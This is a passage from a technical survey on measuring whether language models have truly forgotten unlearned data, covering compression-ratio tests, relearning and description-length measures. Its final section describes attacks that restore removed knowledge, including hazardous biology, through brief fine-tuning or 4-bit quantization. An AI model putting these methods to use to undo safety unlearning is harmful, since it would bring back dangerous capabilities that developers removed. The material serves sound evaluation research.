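The last case was a version of Llama-2 chat that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. It appeared to have forgotten when questioned in English, but it still answered correctly in Russian. It also still assigned higher probabilities to true answers than to false ones. Using optimized prompts, Schwarzschild and colleagues elicited 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. They give the same two figures for the share of texts with a ratio above 1. They conclude that the original strings are still in the weights.

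These experiments lack a model that never saw the material. The 50% suggests that unlearning failed only if a model that had never read Harry Potter would score much lower. It probably would, since none of the news sentences passed the test in Pythia, but that was a different model and a different kind of text. The TOFU result is harder to interpret because an answer about someone's parents mostly repeats words from the question, and the model has to remember only two occupations. If the answer is 20 tokens long, a 19-token prompt passes the test, and that is more than enough to spell out both occupations.

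### Counting the prompt in bits

In a short abstract of their paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues say that a model has memorized a text if it can output the text from a prompt that "has less information in it". Token counts are a poor way to check this, because a token of the prompt usually carries much more information than a token of the text. The search for a prompt can put any of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens in each position, so each token can carry log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. In their critique of unlearning evaluations, Feng and colleagues therefore count a 100-token prompt as about 1,500 bits. The tokens of an English sentence carry less information because they are much easier to predict. At the rate Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, a four-letter token takes about 3 bits. A short sentence with nothing before it takes more, perhaps 5 or 6 bits a token.

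Schwarzschild and colleagues found a four-token prompt, "urgesTOBE quote!", that brings back the 12-token sentence "To be or not to be, that is the question", so the ratio of sentence length to prompt length is 3. But the prompt takes 60 bits to encode, and at 3 to 6 bits a token the sentence would take only 36 to 72 bits under a model that had never seen it, so the prompt may save nothing.

In general, let h be the average number of bits per token that the text costs under such a model. The prompt saves bits only if 15 × |x*| is less than h × |y|, which means that

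ACR > 15 / h.

For a text that takes 5 bits a token to encode, the ratio has to exceed 3, and for one that takes 3 bits a token, it has to exceed 5. The average famous quote in Pythia-1.4B, at 1.17, is well below both. The quote about imperfection does much better, because its two extra tokens take 30 bits, and a model that had never seen the quote would almost certainly need more than that to encode its sixteen words.

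The definition allows a stricter threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that τ(y) could be the compression ratio that arithmetic coding achieves with another model that is certain never to have seen the text. If the uncompressed text counts as 15 bits a token, that ratio is exactly 15/h, and the test is much like the comparison with a reference model used to define unintended memorization. They also suggest using the ratio from an ordinary compression program. When they tried this with SMAZ, a program for short English strings, many fewer of their texts counted as memorized. They kept the threshold at 1 for its practical value, and they count tokens instead of using the model's probabilities because token counts are easier to explain to people without technical training. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, adds that in court the ratio would be one of several pieces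 of evidence and couldn't decide a case alone.

Fifteen bits per token is an upper limit on the information needed to specify the prompt. If one four-token prompt in a thousand produces the quote, a sender and receiver could agree in advance on a random list of prompts, and the sender would need only about 10 bits to give the position of the first one that works. MiniPrompt doesn't measure how common such prompts are, because it stops at the first one it finds. The four-token prompt for Hamlet's line could therefore represent a large saving in bits or none.

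A ratio above 1 shows that some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model output the text. To conclude that the model has stored the text, the auditor also needs to know either that the prompt takes fewer bits to encode than the text would without the stored copy, or that the same search fails on similar texts the model was never trained on.

### Repeating, counting and false alarms

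Models can also output text they haven't stored. A chat model can repeat a passage if the user includes it in the request. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the old passages and 70.6% of the new ones. The compression ratio doesn't count this as memorization, because a prompt that contains the whole text is longer than the text.

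The compression test doesn't handle short instructions with long outputs. "Count from 1 to 1000" makes a chat model produce thousands of tokens from a handful, so the ratio is in the hundreds, even though the model can work out the list without having memorized it. Schwarzschild and colleagues raise this example and reply that such algorithmic prompts are a grey area and outside the scope of a measure meant mainly for creative works.

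That is a reasonable answer for novels, but a developer may also have to delete tables, code or logs. The stricter threshold works better for these because a reference model that can count needs almost no bits per token for the list, so 15/h becomes very large and the list no longer passes. An ordinary compression program couldn't replace the reference model. For example, gzip looks for repeated strings, so it would compress one word repeated 500 times well, but it would shrink the numbers from 1 to 1,000 only a few times over.

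Ordinary sentences can cause false alarms as well. When Cooper and colleagues reran the search on two versions of Llama 2 13B, they found a fault in the released code. In 11 of 16 runs, it reported success for a prompt that didn't produce the text when the model generated an answer. The code checks each token of the text with the correct earlier tokens already in place. This should give the same result as real generation, but the search stops as soon as each correct token is the most likely one, even by a small margin, and tiny numerical differences can then change one of them. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that this affected the published results.

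They therefore used a different rule, under which a prompt succeeds if the model gives the tokens of the text an average probability of at least 0.9 (a geometric mean). With this rule they compressed a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also compressed a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training. Here are both next to the line from Hamlet, with prompts at 15 bits a token:

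| Text | Length of text | Length of prompt | Ratio | Cost of prompt | Cost per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet | 12 tokens | 4 tokens | 3 | 60 bits | 5 bits |
| Gretzky | 17 tokens | 14 tokens | 1.21 | 210 bits | 12.4 bits |
| Brunson | 23 tokens | 22 tokens | 1.05 | 330 bits | 14.3 bits |

Neither sports quote comes close to passing the bit-count test. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but a 210-bit prompt isn't evidence that it did. The Brunson prompt contains several words of the remark, including "possible scenario", just as the Hamlet prompt contains "TO BE". The new rule is also looser than it sounds, because an average probability of 0.9 over 23 tokens gives the whole remark a probability of only about 9%. The Brunson example therefore isn't quite a counterexample to the original definition, which requires the model to output the text exactly.

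Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every token copied from the text, though they haven't tested this. Their main remedy is to run the same search on matched controls, which are texts of the same source, format and length that the model can't have been trained on. A text then counts as memorized only if it scores higher than nearly all the controls. With N controls, the test can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1), or about 1% with 100 controls. If each search takes up to ten hours, 100 controls could take a thousand hours of computing.

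The Associated Press sentences served as informal controls, but they don't much resemble famous quotes. Schwarzschild and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase all 100 quotes, which gave a closer match. In Pythia-1.4B, 11% of the paraphrases had a ratio above 1, compared with 47% of the original quotes. Some of those paraphrases may have kept most of the original wording or already been on the web, so they aren't necessarily all false positives. Still, the difference between the two groups is much stronger evidence of memorization than a single ratio just above 1.

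### Texts that the test misses

The paraphrases tested whether the ratio detects memory of the wording or of the idea. The average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68, so it mostly detects the wording.

The test has a serious gap, because a model might be unable to reproduce any sentence of Mara Velden's biography and still know everything in it. Her birth year alone is too short to test. "1962" is one or two tokens long, and any prompt that identifies whose birth year the auditor wants is longer. The compression ratio is therefore below 1 even for the base model, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. Telephone numbers and passwords have much the same problem.

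A low ratio can also mean that the search missed a shorter prompt, because the length it finds is only an upper bound on the minimum. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated their check on Pythia-1.4B with random search, which tries replacement tokens without using gradients. The share of quotes with a ratio above 1 fell from 47% with GCG to 35%, and the share of Wikipedia sentences fell from 8% to zero. They stress that the overall pattern was the same, but an auditor who had only random search would have cleared every Wikipedia sentence, including those that GCG could compress.

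Even so, researchers have used low ratios as evidence of success. *Obliviate* (2025) tests a method for stopping a model from reproducing protected text on the first five sentences of Harry Potter. The ratio fell below 1, which the paper takes as a sign of "successful unmemorization". This result shows that the search no longer found a short prompt for those exact sentences. A method that made the model change one word in every sentence could achieve the same result, even though the model would retain nearly everything else. Feng and colleagues, who also used the ratio on questions about hazardous subjects, rightly treat a negative result as inconclusive. They treat a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present, but that holds only for ratios well above 1.

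### Softer prompts

MiniPrompt is slow because it has to choose among whole tokens. In *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), who include several of the ratio's inventors, made the search easier by mixing tokens. A model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. They give the model a single "soft" token, a weighted mixture of the vocabulary's vectors, and gradually adjust the weights. With no restriction, one soft token can make the model output any text of reasonable length, so they look for a mixture that produces the target text with as few non-zero weights as possible. They define the adversarial sparsity ratio as √|y| divided by the number of those weights. On the same four kinds of text, the new ratio had a correlation of 0.716 with the old one.

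They also ran the comparison that the 2024 experiments lacked. They turned TOFU into encyclopedia-style articles, left out 20 of the 200 authors, and trained Pythia-1.4B on the rest. Then they searched for soft tokens that would produce the answers in TOFU's original wording, which the articles didn't use. For articles the model had seen 20 times, producing the answers took noticeably fewer weights than before training. For the authors left out, the number of weights did not drop significantly, but codelength did, presumably because the authors GPT-4 invented resemble one another. So the sparsity ratio can detect some knowledge that doesn't depend on exact wording, and here it was less prone to false positives than codelength.

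However, these prompts are large when measured in bits. Many of the mixtures use hundreds of tokens, and specifying which 300 of 50,000 tokens are used takes about 2,600 bits, not counting their weights. Writing out a 30-token answer without a model takes fewer than 500 bits. The number of weights can therefore help compare two models on the same text, but it isn't enough on its own to show that either model has stored the text. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio has no natural threshold.

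Prompt length can be a poor measure of what a model remembers when the prompt is an unrestricted soft token, an input vector trained to make the model reproduce a given text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) recovers up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly from one such vector. Counted by input positions, that is a ratio of 1,568, and the model need not have seen any of the text before. Even a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 32,768 bits, as many as about 2,200 ordinary tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that such a vector may work by steering the model in a brittle way, for instance by capturing its attention, rather than by giving it information it can use flexibly.

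## How many bits does it take to teach the model again?

Searching for a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A tester who has the weights can also train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and see how quickly that material returns. If the model can recite Mara Velden's biography after three more training steps, while a model that never saw it needs three hundred, some of the biography was probably still in the weights.

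The idea of testing unlearning by how quickly a model relearns predates most work on unlearning in language models. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists relearning time as one way to verify unlearning. A later survey with the same title, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), defines it as the number of epochs (full passes over the data) an unlearned model needs to regain the base model's accuracy on the forget set.

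### Forty epochs compared with what?

If an unlearned model takes 40 epochs to relearn the forget set, that could be fast or slow, depending on the learning rate, how hard the material is, and how much the model already knows about similar things. A model trained on ten thousand biographies of novelists will learn Velden's quickly, even if Velden never appeared in its training data.

The Anamnesis Index, described in the 2024 survey, divides the unlearned model's relearning time by the time a retrained model needs. Both times are measured until the model comes within a few per cent of the base model's accuracy, since the last fraction of a per cent can take very long. If the unlearned model needs 40 epochs and the retrained model needs 45, the index is 40/45, or 0.89. By the survey's interpretation, a value this close to 1 would indicate effective unlearning. If the retrained model needs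 400 epochs instead, the index is 0.1, which suggests that a good deal of information remains in the unlearned model.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, replace the stopping time with an area. They complain that earlier work timed relearning in seconds, which gives little idea of what is going on or how to improve a method. Their relearning convergence delay adds up how far the model still is from having relearned the forget set, over all the steps of relearning:

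delay = Σₜ (Lₜ − L*)

Lₜ is the loss on the forget set after t steps, and L* is the loss of a model fully trained on that set. If two models both finish relearning at step 100, but one does nearly all of its relearning in the first five steps, that model has a much smaller delay.

Tran and Woo also prove an upper bound on the delay for gradient descent, under some simplifying assumptions, including a bowl-shaped loss. Let κ be the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the bowl. A large κ means a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent makes slow progress. Each step closes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining gap, so after t steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times what it was at the start. Adding up this series gives

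delay ≤ κ × (L₀ − L*).

If the starting gap is 2, the bound is 20 when κ is 10 and 2,000 when κ is 1,000. Neither the gap nor κ measures information. Gradient ascent can widen the gap by suppressing the right answers, and the shape of the loss surface can raise κ even when the model has lost no information. In many networks, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's by 1,000 changes no output but makes plain gradient descent far slower. Undoing the scaling restores the original model.

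Their own unlearning method is designed to raise both factors. It combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and blends a little fresh random noise into the weights at every step. They justify the noise as a way to raise the condition number. Enough noise can also destroy information, but a long delay doesn't show whether the noise destroyed the information or only made it slower to reach.

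Damage to the model has a similar effect. In Tran and Woo's tests on image classifiers, a rival method called SALUN also had a long delay. But when the task was to forget a random 30% of the data, its accuracy on the retain set was 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained model. A model this damaged may be slow to relearn anything.

The delay may also depend on the optimizer. Tran and Woo applied unlearning to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to stop it from making nude images, then let it relearn with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Adding gradient ascent and noise to SALUN cut the share of nude images from 50% to 25%. It also reduced the delay from 530 to 507, the lowest of the eight versions they tested, so the model relearned faster. In the image classifiers, where they used plain gradient descent, noise had been associated with a long delay. They attribute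 the reversal to Adam. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so Adam may not be the cause, but a score that may change direction with the optimizer is a weak basis for saying what a model contains.

The Stable Diffusion results also have no retrained model for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 507 or 530 is closer to the delay of a model that never saw such images. Tran and Woo try to make the delay as long as possible, but a model that has forgotten should match the retrained model's delay. A much longer delay suggests damage or over-unlearning.

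### Paying for each example in advance

A more basic problem with relearning is that the tester feeds the forgotten data back in. Prequential coding deals with this by counting the bits needed to encode each example before the model trains on it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using two people, Alice and Bob.

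Alice has a list of names with birth years, and Bob has only the names. They have identical copies of a starting model and have agreed on exactly how to train it, down to the learning rate and the random seeds. Alice takes the first name, looks up the probability that the model gives to the right year, and sends the year with arithmetic coding. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model. Both then train their copies on that example, so the copies remain identical, before moving to the next name. At the end Bob has every year and the same trained model as Alice, though she never sent him any weights.

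The total length of Alice's messages is the prequential codelength:

prequential codelength = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

In the formula, xᵢ is the i-th name, yᵢ is its year, and θᵢ₋₁ are the weights after training on the first i − 1 examples. If the model gives the first three years probabilities of 1/64, 1/32 and 1/4, Alice sends 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 bits.

The prequential sum is an area under a learning curve, like Tran and Woo's delay. It counts each fact once, using the model's loss before training on that fact, whereas their sum measures the loss on the same examples repeatedly and doesn't correspond to the length of any message. The prequential sum is the length of a description of the years, given the starting model. The counting argument about short descriptions therefore applies, and a large saving on random years is evidence that the starting weights depend on them.

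Excess description length (EDL) subtracts what the final model would still have to pay for other examples of the same kind:

EDL = prequential codelength − n × L_test

Here n is the number of examples and L_test is the average number of bits the final model needs to encode a new one. Alice and Bob can train on the same examples for any number of passes before measuring L_test. The extra passes don't increase the number of bits Alice sends, because Bob already has the data. If the final model from the three-year example needs 1 bit per new year, its EDL is 13 − 3 = 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret EDL as the information in the training examples that the model has turned into better predictions of other examples.

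Surplus description length, an older measure from a 2021 paper by Whitney and colleagues, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach, whereas EDL subtracts the final model's loss. EDL is never larger than surplus description length, because no trained model can beat the best possible one, and the two measures converge as the trained model approaches the best. The best possible loss is usually unknown, but EDL can be computed from only a training log and some held-out examples.

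### What EDL counts as information

The simplest of Donoway and colleagues' toy models has random labels. If every label is equally likely to be any of k values, encoding one takes log₂ k bits before training. Encoding a new label after training still takes log₂ k bits, because the old labels don't help predict it. The two terms cancel, so EDL is zero however long the model trains. EDL measures only what carries over to other examples, which unintended memorization excludes. A model can therefore memorize a hundred random birth years and still have an EDL of zero.

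EDL can be negative. Suppose too much training on a hundred random years makes a model overconfident, so it needs 8 bits for each new year. The first hundred took 600 bits and another hundred would take 800, so its EDL is −200. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average, provided that no training step makes the model worse on new data.

In another toy model, a single example settles which of many possible rules is right. This matters for forgetting because a little training may release a lot of stored information. Suppose unlearning has taught a model to deflect every question about the forgotten authors. Encoding one author's correct birth year might take 10 bits, because the model gave that answer a very low probability. If training on it undoes the deflection altogether, a hundred other birth years might then take 1 bit each, instead of the 6 bits each that a plain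 code would use. That saves 500 bits, which must have come from the weights, because one random birth year carries no information about the others.

Donoway and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single yes-or-no label can provide as many bits as it takes to name the right rule. A particular label can do this, but sending it then takes just as many bits. If only one rule out of 1,024 gives the answer "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule and so provides 10 bits, but it also takes 10 bits to send because the learner gave it a probability of 1/1,024. A "no" would have taught the learner almost nothing. Averaged over both answers, a yes-or-no label can't provide more than 1 bit. Their formulas for EDL are consistent with this limit, and the point about small pushes doesn't need the stronger claim.

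Learning the format of an answer can distort the measurement. A model that unlearning has trained to say "I don't know" must first learn to reply with a year. If it gives a probability of only 1/16 to starting with a digit, its first few answers each take 4 extra bits to encode, and a careless tester could mistake this for missing knowledge. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the answer that carries the content, or teaching the format beforehand. With Velden and the other invented authors, every year begins with "19", so only the last two digits should count. The retrained model may also not have learned that the years run from 1930 to 1993. If it gives all 100 endings equal probability, each year takes about 6.6 bits at first instead of 6. The tester could avoid this by first training both models on a few invented authors from outside the forget set.

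### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has but doesn't show from fine-tuning that teaches an ability it lacks. In both cases, the model may perform equally poorly beforehand and improve afterwards, but the number of bits should differ. Elicitation should need few bits, and each further example should add fewer than the one before. In teaching, the EDL per example may rise at first, because the model has to learn several parts of the ability before it can do much with any of them.

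They report that experiments with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and another small model supported this on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory requires. In the experiment most useful for questions about forgetting, they controlled what the model knew by first teaching it a skill, such as multiplication in one notation. They then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The earlier training meant that the related task required elicitation rather than teaching, and it cut the amount of information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

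*Bits That Count*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same measure to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance, while teaching the model a new ability to a similar level takes orders of magnitude more information.

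One can also count the bits in a change to the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trains only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. Specifying which parameters to train adds almost no bits, because a random seed agreed in advance can determine them. A thousand random birth years take 6,000 bits, so a patch of 100 parameters can't contain them. If such a patch made an unlearned model give all thousand years correctly, most of that information must have been in the model already.

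None of these experiments used an unlearned model. An ability that a model doesn't show by default may be much easier to elicit than one that an unlearning method has suppressed. There seem to be no published EDL measurements of unlearned models, so the idea that EDL can test forgetting is an inference from the theory.

### A hundred birth years

A hypothetical example shows how the inference can go wrong. The forget set covers 200 fictional authors, each with a birth year drawn at random from 64 possible years. The tester uses 100 of the authors for relearning and holds out the other 100 to measure how many bits the final model needs for a new example.

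The retrained model was never trained on any of the years. Encoding each year takes 6 bits, even for the authors kept back, because the years are random and learning a hundred of them doesn't help predict another. The base model predicts the years for all 200 authors fairly well, so each takes 1 bit throughout. A third model has gone through an unlearning method that hides the years without removing them. At first it gives the right year a probability of about 1/1,000, so encoding the year takes about 10 bits. After 20 examples, relearning has undone the suppression for all the authors, including those it hasn't trained on again, and each year then takes 1 bit.

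| Starting model | Prequential codelength of 100 years | Final cost of 100 new years | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 × 6 = 600 bits | 600 bits | 0 bits |
| Base | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| Unlearned, years hidden | 20 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 280 bits | 100 bits | 180 bits |

EDL is zero both for the model with no information about these authors and for the model with nearly all of it. The hidden model's EDL is 180 bits because undoing the suppression takes 9 extra bits for each of the first 20 years. If the unlearning method had suppressed the years less, so that each took 5 bits to encode, the EDL would be 80 bits, even though the weights would contain exactly the same information.

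For arbitrary facts, then, the informative number is the total codelength compared with the retrained model's. The hidden model needs 280 bits, 320 fewer than the retrained model's 600, and a saving that large on random years can't be luck.

Even this comparison understates what is left in the hidden model. It needs 80 more bits than the retrained model for the first 20 authors' years and 400 fewer for the other 80. A tester who stopped after 30 authors would have used 210 bits, against 180 with the retrained model, and would have seen no sign of the hidden years. The two totals are equal at 36 authors. Alice and Bob could avoid most of the 80 extra bits by using a plain 6-bit code until the model becomes useful. The first 20 years would then take 120 bits and the rest 80 bits, plus about 7 bits for Alice to tell Bob when to switch. The total would be about 207 bits, 393 fewer than with the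 retrained model.

This all assumes that the unlearning method hid all the years through a single mechanism, so that relearning some of them restores the others. Deeb and Roger's attack, which retrains a model on some forgotten facts to recover others, makes the same assumption. If the method hid each year separately, every year would take 10 bits, including the last. The total would be 1,000 bits and the EDL would be zero, so both measures would wrongly suggest that the model retained nothing.

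### When the forget set teaches a skill

EDL is more useful when the forget set contains something that a model can learn from examples and apply to new ones. Donoway and colleagues have a toy model for this, in which a task consists of many separate rules and one example is enough to learn a rule. Suppose the forget set is a textbook for an invented language with 100 grammar rules. An exercise takes 6 bits to encode if the model hasn't learned the rule it depends on, and 1 bit if it has. The tester uses 1,000 exercises, enough for practically every rule to come up.

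The retrained model needs 5 extra bits the first time each rule appears, so its total is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 bits. After training, it needs 1 bit for a new exercise, which gives an EDL of 500. The base model needs 1,000 bits in total and has an EDL of zero. If the language is hidden in another model in the same way as the birth years, that model needs 10 bits for each of the first 20 exercises and 1 bit for each of the other 980, for a total of 1,180 bits and an EDL of 180. Here the model that never learned the language has the large EDL, and a value well below it suggests that the unlearned model still has some of the skill.

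A developer can spoil this comparison by suppressing the skill more strongly. If the first 20 exercises take 30 bits each to encode, the hidden model's EDL rises to 580 bits, more than if it had never learned the language. The way EDL changes with the number of examples can also mislead. In the toy model of teaching, EDL per example rises until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per rule, or 179 exercises here, and then declines. But a hidden skill that stays inaccessible for 19 exercises and becomes available at the twentieth also produces a rise, from zero to 9 bits per example, before the decline. Someone looking for the pattern of elicitation could mistake this model for one learning the language from scratch.

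It therefore seems safer to report the total codelength and the final number of bits per new example separately, next to the same two numbers for a retrained model. In the language example, suppression can raise the total codelength, but the model with hidden knowledge still gets down to 1 bit per exercise after 20 exercises. The retrained model needs a few hundred to get close to that.

### The training method is part of the measurement

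A prequential codelength depends on both the starting model and the training method. Donoway and colleagues give the example of two runs of gradient descent on the same problem, one with a learning rate ten times lower. The slower run makes poor predictions for longer, so it has a longer codelength, even if both runs end with the same model. They consider this dependence desirable because training methods differ in how efficiently they learn from data.

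The effect of the learning rate is mostly a nuisance for an auditor. If a learning rate ten times lower kept the birth years hidden for 200 examples instead of 20, all 100 years would take 10 bits each to encode and the test would miss them. Large batches also weaken the test, because the model encodes a whole batch before it trains on any of it. With batches of 50, the first batch would take 500 bits and the second 50, which would reduce the saving from 320 bits to 50.

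The auditor can try many training methods on the unlearned model and keep the lowest total bit count, as long as that total includes the few bits needed to specify the chosen method. Trying many methods also makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test. An unlearning method designed to withstand gradient descent may fail against Adam, as Tran and Woo's results with Stable Diffusion suggest.

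Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use prequential coding to estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained predictor. They note that the answer depends on the learning algorithm, which can have any amount of prior knowledge about the task built into it. A test of forgetting uses this dependence to measure any prior knowledge in the unlearned weights. The retrained model shows how the same algorithm performs without that knowledge. Everything else about the two runs must be identical, including the optimizer, batches and examples.

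The order of the examples has to be the same too. For examples drawn at random, the expected codelength doesn't depend on the order, but the result of any single run does, and Donoway and colleagues advise reporting how much it varies. The auditor must also fix the order without looking at the birth years. If Alice could choose the order after seeing the years, she could use it to encode most of the information in them, because specifying one ordering of 100 authors takes about 525 bits and the years contain 600 bits.

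## What do extraction attacks recover from models said to have forgotten?

Researchers have attacked unlearned models in many ways and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested hid much of what they were supposed to remove. How much an attacker can recover depends on whether they have the weights and some of the forgotten facts, the weights alone, a chat window, or a copy of the model from before the deletion.

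### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger test whether retraining a model on some forgotten facts brings back others. They divide the forget set into two groups, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both. Then they retrain the model on T and test it on V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing all of T doesn't help anyone guess V.

They prepared four datasets for this:

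- Years asks when events of the 20th century happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain.
- MMLU is a broad exam for language models, which they sorted into ten subject groups with little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, because they filtered out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. No model could know these, so they first had to fine-tune the model on them.

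Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits made up T, for a total of 628 facts, and the fifth was V.

The main model was Llama 3 8B, and they tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The other method trains the model on random incorrect answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of asking for it. In the main results, they counted only unlearning that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material. The measure of success for the attack is

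recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the base model after retraining on T).

The base model is also retrained on T, so gains from practice with the question format don't count as recovery. If the unlearned model ends at 66% and the base model at 75%, the recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%.

For the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The attack was small, with at most six passes over the 628 facts. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On Years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Retraining on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

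The result was different on Random Birthdays, where RMU's recovery rate was still high but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answers were below 35%. Even 35% overstates what was left, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached 31.2% on V at best after retraining on T. Since the base model can't score above 100%, a model with no information could have a recovery rate of 31% or more. Gradient difference and random incorrect answers may therefore have removed nearly everything.

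Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one fine-tuned dataset, but they warn that tests of this kind may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. The warning also applies to TOFU, which starts by teaching a model invented facts. The birthday result also changed when the dataset was corrected. An early version accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, and the attack did recover the information from models trained on it. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result reversed for two of the three methods.

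### Retraining on almost nothing

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used far less training. They took a published version of Zephyr-7B that had been trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 29.9%. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five examples from the forget set raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so nearly all of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

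Ten examples from the retain set, which by design excludes the hazardous material, were enough to bring the model back to 61.6%. With a thousand such examples, every unlearning method tested lost its effect completely.

For comparison, another Zephyr model was trained to refuse hazardous questions, which isn't expected to remove knowledge. That model went from 27.9% to 57.3% after the same five forget-set examples. So RMU, which is supposed to do more than refusal training, was slightly easier to undo.

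NPO did better, reaching only 47.4% after five forget-set examples and 52.7% after ten from the retain set. Łucki and colleagues think it may unlearn more deeply, although it also reduced the model's general ability more. A model may not need to know much biology to score 47.4%, since *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test.

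### Rounding the weights

An attack can also work without data or training. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this routine step can bring forgotten material back.

The cause is rounding. The simplest scheme divides the largest weight in a block by 2ᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of bits, and rounds every weight in the block to a multiple of the result. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.312 to 0.318.

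| Precision | Step | 0.312 becomes | 0.318 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 | 0.3125 | 0.31875 |
| 4 bits | 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Rounding to 8 bits preserves the change that unlearning made to the weight, but rounding to 4 bits gives the same value as it would have without unlearning. If weights are spread evenly between rounding points 0.1 apart, a change of 0.006 has about a 6% chance of moving a weight across a rounding boundary. *QUAIL* (2026) uses half a step as its threshold. When the change is smaller than that, the original and unlearned weights will more often than not round to the same value.

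Most unlearning makes only small changes to a model because developers want to preserve the rest of it. The highest learning rate in the MUSE benchmark is a thirtieth of the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that protect the retain set, using MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. At full precision, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantization they kept 83%, while 8-bit quantization made little difference. NPO with extra training on the retain set had cut verbatim recall of Harry Potter to 0.4 on a scale of 100, but rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 66.0. After the same rounding, the base model scored 85.3 and a model retrained without the books scored 13.6, so guessing can't explain the recovery. The test can't have supplied the text either, because this kind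 of rounding is a fixed calculation on the weights and uses nothing from the forget set.

Later papers confirm that quantization can restore unlearned knowledge, but they differ on how much. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that knowledge returned after 4-bit quantization with every gradient-based method it tested, though the measured gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantizing the unlearned model raised its MUSE score for knowledge of the forgotten news by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but lowered its score for the forgotten books by 5.4 points. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits.

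One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. If a developer concentrates an update of the same overall size in 1% of the weights, each of those weights moves ten times as far. *Forgetting That Sticks* does this by locating the weights that carry the knowledge. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) substantially improves robustness on MUSE by perturbing only about 0.1% of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues had already tried higher learning rates on selected parts of the model. In the Harry Potter case, this kept verbatim recall at zero after quantization, but when combined with a version of gradient ascent, it also cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2.

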